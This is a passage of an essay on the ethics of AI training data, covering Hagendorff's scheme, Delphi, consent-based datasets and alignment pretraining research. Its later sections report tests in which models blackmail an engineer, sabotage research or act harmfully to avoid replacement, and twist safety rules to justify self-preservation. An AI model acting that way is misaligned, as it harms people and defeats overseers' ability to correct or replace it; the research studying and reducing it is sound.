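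Paternalism is a worry because a small group would decide which behaviour a machine copies, and millions of users would live with the result. Hagendorff answers that the aim is to benefit as many people as possible, and that developers already build values into their products without asking anyone, so they should do it carefully. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers could avoid the choice, but it doesn't show that developers are the right people to make it. In the journal version, he adds that a wider coalition, including social scientists and standards bodies, should share the decision.

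He answers the charge of secrecy by saying that companies should publish and justify their criteria, and he expects most people to agree that cars should be safe and that search engines shouldn't promote extremism. They probably would, but agreeing with these goals doesn't mean accepting the method. The published criteria would also reveal that the safe car was trained without data from drivers with low incomes or poor mental health.

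The privacy objection is the most damaging, because the scheme needs surveillance to work. In the preprint of *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, Hagendorff (2020) wrote that this objection "is true and cannot be disagreed with". He replied that the scheme doesn't necessarily require more tracking than companies already do, but called this defence "a weak excuse". In the journal version, he left out the first admission and wrote that the defence "might be a weak argument". In that version he also recommended techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that it reveals little about any one person, but he conceded that noise reduces accuracy and that anonymisation may not fully protect people.

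To drop a driver's recordings because she seems neurotic, a company must first infer that she is neurotic and link this to her recordings. She would object to this profiling, and anonymising the finished dataset doesn't undo it. Selecting on driving alone would still involve monitoring, but it wouldn't require a psychological profile.

Hagendorff is less worried about wrong guesses, because training uses data from many people and only an overwhelming number of errors would skew the model. That is true of random errors, but if the software wrongly classifies people who write in one dialect as poorly educated, it can remove nearly all of them while its overall error rate stays low.

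He accepts that the scheme discriminates and defends it with the example of hiring firefighters. The job requires lifting heavy weights, so a fair test will favour men, and the bias is acceptable because the task demands it. But a woman who can lift the weights passes that test, whereas a careful young man whose recordings count for less because of his age and sex is never tested on his own conduct. The example therefore supports selecting on conduct and counts against selecting on sex. Being left out of a training set harms a person far less than being refused a job. The greater harm may be to users whose way of speaking or driving the system never learned.

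Finally, a shop that recommends sustainable but more expensive goods may sell less, and a platform that promotes calmer content may lose advertising revenue. Hagendorff replies that profit doesn't justify harm and that companies should have other goals too, though he admits the scheme will struggle wherever profit is the only goal. One of his own examples shows how serious this problem is. According to a report he cites, Facebook's leadership rejected a proposal from internal committees to give less weight to hyperactive users on the far right and far left.

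### Delphi and the step from "is" to "ought"

Under Hagendorff's scheme, somebody has to decide which people are morally better. A developer might hope to avoid that decision by asking many people what they think is right and training a system on their answers. The Allen Institute for AI did roughly this with Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments from crowd workers. On examples it had not seen, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading language model. It also handled some changes of context well, judging that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is acceptable, and that killing a bear to please a child is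 wrong.

The public demonstration of Delphi exposed its weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes outputs that rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi also made errors involving the law. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' own example, that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

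*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) replied to the first version of the Delphi paper, partly by criticizing its data. All the source datasets drew at least partly on Reddit, several of them on a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the annotators whose backgrounds were known were mostly white and American. Some of Delphi's judgments weren't moral ones, such as calling it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.

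Better data would fix those faults, but Talat and colleagues also reject the method. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of what people think. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that answers "it's wrong" about a new situation is telling people what they ought to do, whatever its makers intended. Later uses of Delphi support this argument, because its verdicts guide what other systems do. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues list follow-up work that uses Delphi to align game-playing agents with social norms and to detect unsafe dialogue.

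A survey can show that most crowd workers disapprove of an action, but concluding that a machine should treat the action as wrong also requires assuming that these people are right, or that a machine should defer to them even when they are mistaken. No amount of survey data can establish either assumption, because both are about what ought to be done.

Talat and colleagues compare Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. They argue that averaging moral views is a category error because morality has no answer that anyone can check, as the ox's weight can be checked. Their conclusion about majorities holds even if there are moral facts and the crowd is estimating them, because averages work when individual errors cancel out, and shared prejudices don't cancel. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which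 is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A model trained on those opinions would learn the prejudice.

They add that moral views improve through argument, as they did over slavery, and that nobody can argue with a statistical average or hold it responsible. They would prefer to build safety into machines directly, as a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics. That approach works for many tools but not for a chatbot whose users ask whether to report a colleague or leave a marriage. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, point out that millions of people already use AI systems to help them make decisions. These systems will express some norms even if their developers never chose them.

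The revised Delphi paper, whose authors include the philosopher Regina Rini, describes the system's purpose more modestly, drawing on John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls described a way of building ethics up from people's moral judgments, and in 1971 he added principles of justice that can overrule popular beliefs. Delphi supplies only the part that starts from people's judgments. This is much better than treating the crowd as correct, but it leaves somebody else to supply the principles and decide when they should overrule popular beliefs. In his 1951 essay, Rawls also relied only on the judgments of reasonable, well-informed and sympathetic people, which is closer to Hagendorff's approach than to consulting an open crowd.

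Hagendorff avoids the tyranny of the majority by not averaging over everyone, but he still needs the same missing premise. A developer must already have a standard of good conduct to find the people who meet it. This is manageable for driving, since fewer deaths are better on almost any moral view. For chatbots that discuss politics or family life, the developer relies mostly on their own values to choose admirable people, who then mainly supply examples of those values.

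Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mostly check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. A model that had learned from people wiser than the average rater would lose marks on such a test wherever it disagreed with the raters.

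## The case for putting the rights of people in the data first

Hagendorff conceded in his preprint that the privacy objection to his scheme was true, but he kept the scheme. People who put rights first think the objection was reason enough to drop it. In their view, a developer must have the right to use someone's data before asking how much good it would do. Consent and privacy are therefore constraints that a developer can't violate just to make a model more helpful.

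### Principles from research on human subjects

The best-known grounds for this view come from medical research. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, US government researchers withheld treatment from Black men for decades and deceived them about it. The scandal led to a national commission in 1974, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 2024 Kristen Greene and four colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, proposed applying these principles to AI research, though their paper is not official guidance.

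Respect for persons would require informed consent, which developers skip when they scrape the web. Beneficence would mean designing a project to keep the risk to participants low, and justice would mean selecting them fairly. The Common Rule, a federal regulation from 1991, already requires researchers to get consent, but only in government research, so companies can ignore it. Greene says the team is asking for thoughtfulness, not more regulation.

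Copying a blogger's recipe is much less dangerous than leaving a patient's syphilis untreated. US research rules reflect this difference by treating data that is already public as "minimal risk", so ethics boards rarely review its use. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object that harmless-looking data can reveal private facts once somebody combines it, and that developers have used photographs of faces to predict sexual orientation and criminality. Their objection is strong for faces and posts about illness but weak for recipes, which suggests that people's claim to be asked before their data is used gets stronger the more the data exposes them.

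The Belmont principles also don't establish that consent comes first. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, lists among the criticisms of the report that it doesn't rank its principles or explain what to do when they conflict. The Belmont commission worried mostly about researchers including people they should have left alone. The NIST team also worries about leaving people out, because face recognition trained mainly on one group works less well on others. Asking everyone for permission can leave more people out, so the principles conflict here.

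Anyone who puts rights first needs the premise that using people without permission wrongs them in a way that benefits to others don't cancel. Most people accept this for experiments on bodies. For training data, the premise is most plausible when the resulting system also harms the people in the data. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) gives the example of teams that seek images from racial minorities to make a system less biased. Police can then use the improved system for predictive policing in those communities.

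### What Andrews and colleagues ask of curators

Andrews and colleagues, who worked at Sony AI, turned principles like these into instructions for collecting images of people. The instructions are meant for datasets that test computer vision systems, and these datasets are much smaller than the ones used for training.

Andrews and colleagues recommend that a team write a purpose statement before collecting any data, setting out why it wants the data, what the data should contain, who may use it and for what. Most dataset documentation is written after collection, when a team can adjust the stated purpose to fit the data it ended up with. Writing the statement first also guards against "purpose creep", where people agree to one use of their data and it ends up being used for another. They suggest that reviewers approve the plan before collection starts, as some journals already do for experiments.

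They also tell curators not to repurpose old datasets. COCO, a popular collection of everyday scenes, has no information about the people in its pictures, so researchers who use it to study bias have to pay strangers to guess who is a woman or who is Black. Of 28 vision datasets that researchers used to study fairness between 2014 and 2021, only eight were made with fairness in mind.

Andrews and colleagues say that people consent only if they get enough information, understand it, and face no pressure. People must also have the right to change their minds. The makers of FFHQ, a dataset of faces scraped from the web, let people opt out, but few could know they were in it. For children, Andrews and colleagues want both a guardian's permission and the child's own agreement, and a child's refusal should be final. They warn that payment can also undermine consent, citing an attempt to reduce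 racial bias by approaching homeless people of colour for their images.

Even real consent doesn't make every project acceptable. One team got informed consent for a study that trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. The volunteers could consent for themselves, but not for the Uyghurs whom the Chinese state might watch with such a model.

Finally, curators should ask people to describe themselves. In one large image set, annotators could not assign an age group to 40.2% of the people. Curators often discard pictures when annotators disagree about race, which can remove people of mixed ancestry from a dataset meant to be diverse. Andrews and colleagues would collect exact age, pronouns and ancestry, and allow answers outside the listed categories.

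In *Ethical Data Curation for AI*, Leavy, Siapera and O'Sullivan (2021) begin by asking whose knowledge the data contains. They draw on feminist theories of knowledge and critical theories of race, which hold that what people know depends partly on their social position. They ask curators to look for missing perspectives and include them. For example, hospital notes record what doctors thought of patients' pain, and a curator could add patients' own accounts.

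This fits well with self-description, but less well with consent. Some groups are missing from the data because nobody recorded them, and others because they would rather stay out. A curator can't tell which without asking them.

### Fairness tests need sensitive data

To test whether a face detector works worse for older Black women, someone needs pictures of people known to be older Black women. Without such sensitive data, nobody can run the test, just as nobody can check job applications for sexism if the gender column has been deleted. So protecting people from unfair systems means collecting the information that privacy rules are meant to guard. Andrews and colleagues accept this, and point out that the UK's data regulator allows organisations to collect sensitive attributes for fairness purposes, and that staying out of a dataset doesn't stop a system from misjudging you.

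IBM's Diversity in Faces, released in 2019, is a well-known attempt to make face recognition fairer without asking the people pictured for consent. IBM labelled about a million faces with features such as skin colour, estimated age and the distances between parts of the face, using photographs that photographers had shared on Flickr under Creative Commons licences. Andrews and colleagues call this reliance on the photographer's licence the "Creative Commons loophole". A photographer can license a portrait, but that doesn't settle the sitter's privacy rights. Illinois law requires consent for biometric data even when an image is public, and Illinois residents sued IBM under it.

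### Sony's attempt to do it properly

Sony AI has since built an alternative called FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). The people pictured all signed consent forms and supplied most of the labels themselves, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage.

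According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), users may use the images only to evaluate systems or to train tools that detect or reduce bias. People in the images can withdraw and keep their pay. Sony then has 30 days to act on the request, and it tells every user to delete the old version. But withdrawal does not affect anything that others have already built with the data.

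The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform added around $450,000. Xiang and colleagues give an average of $10.75 per image across all 28,703 images they collected. The full $758,500 comes to about $74 per image released, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project at some point over two to three years.

The team dropped 5,855 images, a fifth of the total, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because something suggested that the person submitting the picture was not the person in it. Vendors probably encouraged this by offering more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. The team then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them online. If that rate holds for those nobody searched for, pictures of another 50 or 60 people may be suspect.

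FHIBE has other weaknesses. Participants had to pass an English test, and residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington and mainland China could not take part. Its pictures are also less varied than scraped ones, with people mostly centred and close to the camera. Many models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so a developer who tested only on FHIBE might think a system was more reliable than it is.

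Dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together also leaves few in each group, with a median of nine images across 1,234 groups. If a detector finds every face in nine independent images, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Xiang and colleagues sensibly compared the best- and worst-served groups only among those with at least ten people, but that leaves many small groups unchecked.

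Still, FHIBE's detailed labels let the team find out why three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she", something larger datasets could not have shown. The team traced the gap to these people's more varied hairstyles. A developer could respond by improving how the model handles varied hairstyles instead of collecting more women's faces. Careful labels on a small number of willing people therefore reduced the need to collect data from others, which slightly eases the conflict between fairness and privacy.

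### Why curators fall short

Most teams have less money than Sony to spend on building datasets. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 30 people who had each built at least one dataset with fairness in mind. These curators took fairness to mean diverse content, decent treatment of the people involved, and open release, and they struggled with all three.

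One curator said that money can buy very good data, but still found medical experts hard to recruit even at $75 to $100 an hour. Funders didn't want to pay for maintenance, and machine learning researchers advance their careers more by building new models than by preparing data carefully. One curator described clients who saw no reason to spend more once 99% of their customers were fine.

Some of the obstacles came from rules meant to protect people. One curator wanted annotators from varied backgrounds, but in some countries it may be illegal to ask about them. Another prepared a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prohibited releasing it. To avoid copyright problems, some curators stored only links to images, and the links later broke. When links break unevenly, a balanced dataset becomes unbalanced.

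Outside vendors made it hard to check how workers were treated. One curator believed the pay was fair but couldn't get the figures, because the vendor kept them confidential.

These interviews suggest that curators who don't care are not the only cause of unethical datasets. But the sample leaves out people who never tried to build a fair dataset, and it leans towards North America and Europe. Sony funded the study, and some of its authors also worked on the 2023 recommendations and FHIBE. A research group with no stake in the approach could provide a useful check on the study, the recommendations and FHIBE.

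### What permission costs a language model

At $10.75 each, a billion images would cost $10.75 billion, so nobody is likely to build a training set the way Sony built FHIBE. Text raises the same problem of scale. Instead of asking each person, developers have tried the cheaper options of using only text whose owners have already allowed reuse, or using everything except text whose owners have objected.

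Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) took the first route in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They gathered about 8 terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, including commercially. They rejected sources where they suspected "license laundering", in which someone puts an open licence on work that isn't theirs. They also avoided text written by language models because its legal status is unsettled.

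They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The table compares them with two of Meta's Llama models of the same size, trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Comma, 1 trillion | Llama 1 | Comma, 2 trillion | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
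| Coding (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

On average, then, using only permitted data doesn't seem to reduce performance, but Comma does well on subjects academics and programmers write about and poorly on ordinary life. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on material such as personal blogs, hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. In a more controlled experiment, they trained identical small models on different datasets and found a similar result. The model trained on the Comma data scored 39.9 on HellaSwag, against 48.2 for the one trained on FineWeb, a scraped web collection, while the two were almost level on academic questions.

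The licensing rule's larger drawback is that it limits the quantity of data. After filtering, Comma's dataset holds roughly 460 billion tokens of distinct text, so the longer training run repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3 on the same tests. Kandpal and colleagues say that they can't reliably compare Comma with a model that had so much more training. That is fair, but a developer who follows their rule can't get 36 trillion tokens of distinct text from this collection, so the rule accounts for part of the gap. That part may shrink, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

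An open licence isn't quite consent to AI training, since Kandpal and colleagues admit that people who chose one may never have thought about that use. The licence also covers only the author. A woman who puts her divorce diary online under an open licence has given permission for herself, but not for her ex-husband, who is in it too.

### Treating silence as permission

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the national supercomputing centre and trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so opting out later doesn't remove pages already collected. The Apertus team applied the rules as they stood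 in January 2025 to everything collected since 2013.

Honouring the opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. On six tests of general language understanding, the larger model averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. It did less well on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, where it scored 65.2% against 71.9% for OLMo 2, an open model less than half its size. These results show that a developer can honour opt-outs and still get a model that is competitive on some tests. They can't show how much of any gap comes from the opt-outs, because the models differ in many other ways.

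Apertus loses so much less text than the Common Pile because its developers assumed they could use a site if they couldn't find a robots.txt file. Whoever runs the website controls that file, so a member of the self-harm forum can't use it to protect her own posts. The developers replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat text word for word. These measures reduce the harm from using her posts but don't give her a say in whether they are used.

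### Does consent shut people out?

The most serious objection to putting rights first is that it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out non-English text, and their model, Comma, has little knowledge of everyday life. FHIBE excluded people who couldn't read English. If the data includes only people with the time, education and confidence to agree to take part, models will serve everyone else worse, without their consent.

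This is partly right, but some of the problems attributed to consent have other causes. Kandpal and colleagues chose to focus on English, though openly licensed text exists in many languages. Asking people for their data can also reach those whom scraping misses. Almost 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, compared with 3% or less in three widely used scraped datasets. Hernández-Cano and colleagues respected opt-outs and still kept all 1,811 languages in their web collection, losing a smaller share of their non-English text than of their English text.

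Andrews and colleagues go further and question the demand for scale itself. They want funders to move money from methods that need large amounts of data to careful collection, and they note that companies spend freely on training models but neglect to pay the people whose data they use. This is a convincing criticism of priorities but a hopeful prediction, because a company that gives up most of its data while its rivals keep theirs will probably lose customers to them.

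Putting people's rights first still has drawbacks, and how far they are worth accepting depends on the data. Strict consent makes sense for faces, medical records and accounts of abuse, where exposure can do lasting harm. It also makes sense for the self-harm forum, even though its posts are technically public. For published articles and software manuals, respecting opt-outs protects most of what matters and sacrifices fairly little.

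A developer that leaves the forum out can still try to help its users. It could pay a few hundred people who have been through the same thing to write messages in their own words, with the right to withdraw them, and use these to test whether the model recognises distress. At FHIBE's price of $74 per item, 2,000 messages would cost about $148,000. The people in most danger would be hard to recruit, and it would be wrong to press them. But if the model failed the test, the developer would know what kind of help it was failing to give, and could pay willing people to write examples of that help.

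## The case for adding examples and explanations of good conduct

After leaving out the self-harm forum, a developer might pay willing people to write good replies. This is a small example of a broader approach, whose supporters think developers should concentrate on adding text that shows or explains good conduct and worry less about removing text that shows bad conduct. Unlike Hagendorff's scheme, this approach can teach a machine conduct that people haven't already shown, and it needs no psychological profiles. In the main experiments, AI models wrote the new text, most of which concerns how an AI system should behave when it could gain something by deceiving or disobeying people.

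### Why stories about AI might affect an AI

When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model predicts what such a character would do from whatever it learned about AI systems in pretraining. That includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers warning that AI systems might deceive their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when playing a character. If the AI characters in the data mostly behave badly, a model asked to play one may behave badly too, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

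Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspects that something like this happened to Claude 4. In one fictional test, Claude 4 handled a company's email and learned that an engineer was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. It sometimes threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which it had no tools.

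In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Only an experiment on the pretraining data could show that the underlying behaviour came from science fiction.

### A controlled test of good and bad stories

Tice and colleagues ran that experiment by training versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varying only the material about AI. One version got ordinary data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other text to fill the gap. The remaining two got ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version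 and well in the other. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The team had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

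| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about AIs behaving well helped far more than removing text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered training data rarely or never showed an AI facing a serious temptation, whereas the added stories often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

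For each question in the first column, the training data included an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. Having seen these answers probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the model improved almost as much on the questions in the second column, which had no matching documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, in the same two-option format, so a model that had merely learned to pick the more obedient-sounding option would do well on both.

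The evidence that bad stories do harm is much weaker. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the 51% in the table could mean that the model had learned to misbehave or was guessing. On the questions without matching documents, the bad stories made no difference. The drop from 45% to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI has a bad influence, though the filtered model also saw more repeated text.

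Picking the better of two options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task in which nobody points out the temptation, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge. Their models were too weak for realistic tests because the team used its computing budget to train several small models instead of one capable one.

### What remained after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model given good stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model given ordinary data. So the effect persisted, at least through this fairly simple post-training.

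Without that instruction, the good-story model scored 13.2%, slightly worse than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with AIs that deceive people or seek power, and the safety examples in post-training, which mostly dealt with users who ask for something dangerous or abusive.

The model given bad stories ended up behaving better than the one given ordinary data, though still worse than the one given good stories. This suggests that bad examples don't always make a model worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to represent misconduct clearly, which made the misconduct easier to suppress in post-training, as other researchers have found with toxic text. But the timing seems to matter, since some models that were given the bad stories only late in training still behaved worse after post-training.

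Adding stories of good conduct also lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to 45%. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, but the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, and on physical common sense from 66% to 55%. Each model was trained only once, so some of this may be chance. Adding the stories only in midtraining or afterwards reduced the average loss to about two percentage points.

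Adding the good stories late worked nearly as well. One model was trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the very end of pretraining, half of them synthetic, and made misaligned choices just 15.2% of the time after post-training. Many developers who start from another developer's base model could therefore use the method, provided they can afford some further training.

### Showing good behaviour or explaining it

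Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce blackmail by generating scenarios that resembled their tests and training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then produced new responses to the same kind of scenario, using instructions that told the model to think carefully about its role, act openly and oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the responses. The behaviour was the same as before, but the responses now discussed the ethics of the situation. In one, the model points out that altering performance data would falsify records. Training on the best set of these responses cut misconduct to about 3%.

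Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That may be right, but the responses also differed in attitude, because the instructions called for honesty, deference and respect for rules. A cleaner experiment would train a second model on the better responses with the explanations removed.

Their most efficient dataset contained no scenarios in which the AI was tempted. Instead, users described their own dilemmas, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this matched the result of 85 million tokens of imitation tests, with misconduct at around 1%. The team built the set in six steps:

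1. Split Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
5. Generate a reply, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation next to the relevant section and rewrite the reply to fit it better.

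Leaving out step 4 raised misconduct to 2%, within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the 22% the team started with. The quality of the answers therefore mattered much more than the subject of the questions. Similarly, in PALMS, the first answers worked poorly and OpenAI hired a professional writer. This also means that the selection rule depends on Claude's reading of the constitution. If Claude consistently misreads a section, the model will learn that misreading from the rewritten replies.

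Training on the advice set also seems to carry over to new situations better than training on the imitation tests. The model trained on the advice set did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on imitation tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5 did. These two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison between the experimental models is more informative.

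Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution together with fiction about admirable AIs. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories narrated an AI's thoughts during an ordinary difficult conversation, as it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. The team doesn't know whether this portrayal of good mental health matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

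The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. But this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so the rewards pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Rewarding the model for completing a task by any means would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

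### The same examples can teach different values

Explanations may help because examples alone don't reveal why someone acted as they did. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two model specs, which are descriptions of how a model should behave. One explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents discussing the first spec and another copy on documents discussing the second, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese.

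The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. A curator who inspected only the conversations could not have predicted this difference.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem, models that act harmfully to avoid being replaced. They wrote a spec that explains why fear of being replaced can distort judgment, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models first on documents about the spec and then on simple conversations that followed it. In the test, each model managed a company's email, learned that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on only the documents or only the conversations did not come close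 to these results.

The documents also reduced the number of example conversations the models needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the setup. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The documents may therefore add little for a developer with plenty of good examples, but the test was too easy to be sure, because both methods brought misconduct close to zero.

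The team also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated them briefly, another added many subrules, and a third used the extra length to explain the values behind the rules. Both longer specs reduced misconduct. Explanations were better at preventing models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm, which Qwen2.5-32B did 20% of the time with the brief rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For example, a model might argue that a rule about protecting the company obliges it to prevent its own replacement. That argument is harder to make if the spec includes the reasons people need to be able to replace the model.

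### Compassion for animals

The studies so far concern values that AI companies already train for, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new data from the effects of other training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals partly because developers pay it little attention. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents that present concern for animal welfare as a normal part of competent work. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

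The models answered 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and similar subjects, and another AI model graded the answers. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the one trained on questions and answers. But the document-trained model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other from only 0.19 million, so the comparison can't show that documents are the better format.

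The effect faded quickly. After 2,500 samples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference too small to be significant. According to the paper's list of contributions, the increase in compassion survived later training, but the abstract's statement that the advantage disappeared fits these results better.

In a separate comparison, the animal documents also made models more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. This gain was still significant after further training. The models may have retained general compassion better than compassion towards animals specifically, or the two tests may just differ in sensitivity.

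Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect they lost the effect because they trained a model that was already an assistant on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues trained a base model. Another likely reason is that Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens.

### How easily later training undoes the effect

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests the method's limits on models of up to about 110 billion parameters. It uses an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work, or choose the cheapest crews.

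Researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. After this training, the model followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts. In conversation it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as much as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

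Some probability theory helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. Suppose the documents give a model certain odds of following the charter instead of profit. Each later example multiplies those odds by

P(example | charter) / P(example | profit).

If both motives lead to the same choice, as in the cheese experiment, the ratio is 1 and the odds set by the documents don't change, however many examples are in the training data. An example that favours profit has a ratio below 1. Even if each such example were only 5% more likely under profit, 164 of them would shift the odds towards profit by a factor of about 3,000.

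Neural networks don't literally do this calculation, but it shows that 2% is less trivial than it sounds. Seeking profit explains all 8,192 examples, while following the charter explains only 98% of them. Mistakes in real training data may be less consistent. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured each side. By this calculation the two sets should roughly cancel out, but the motives from midtraining still weakened.

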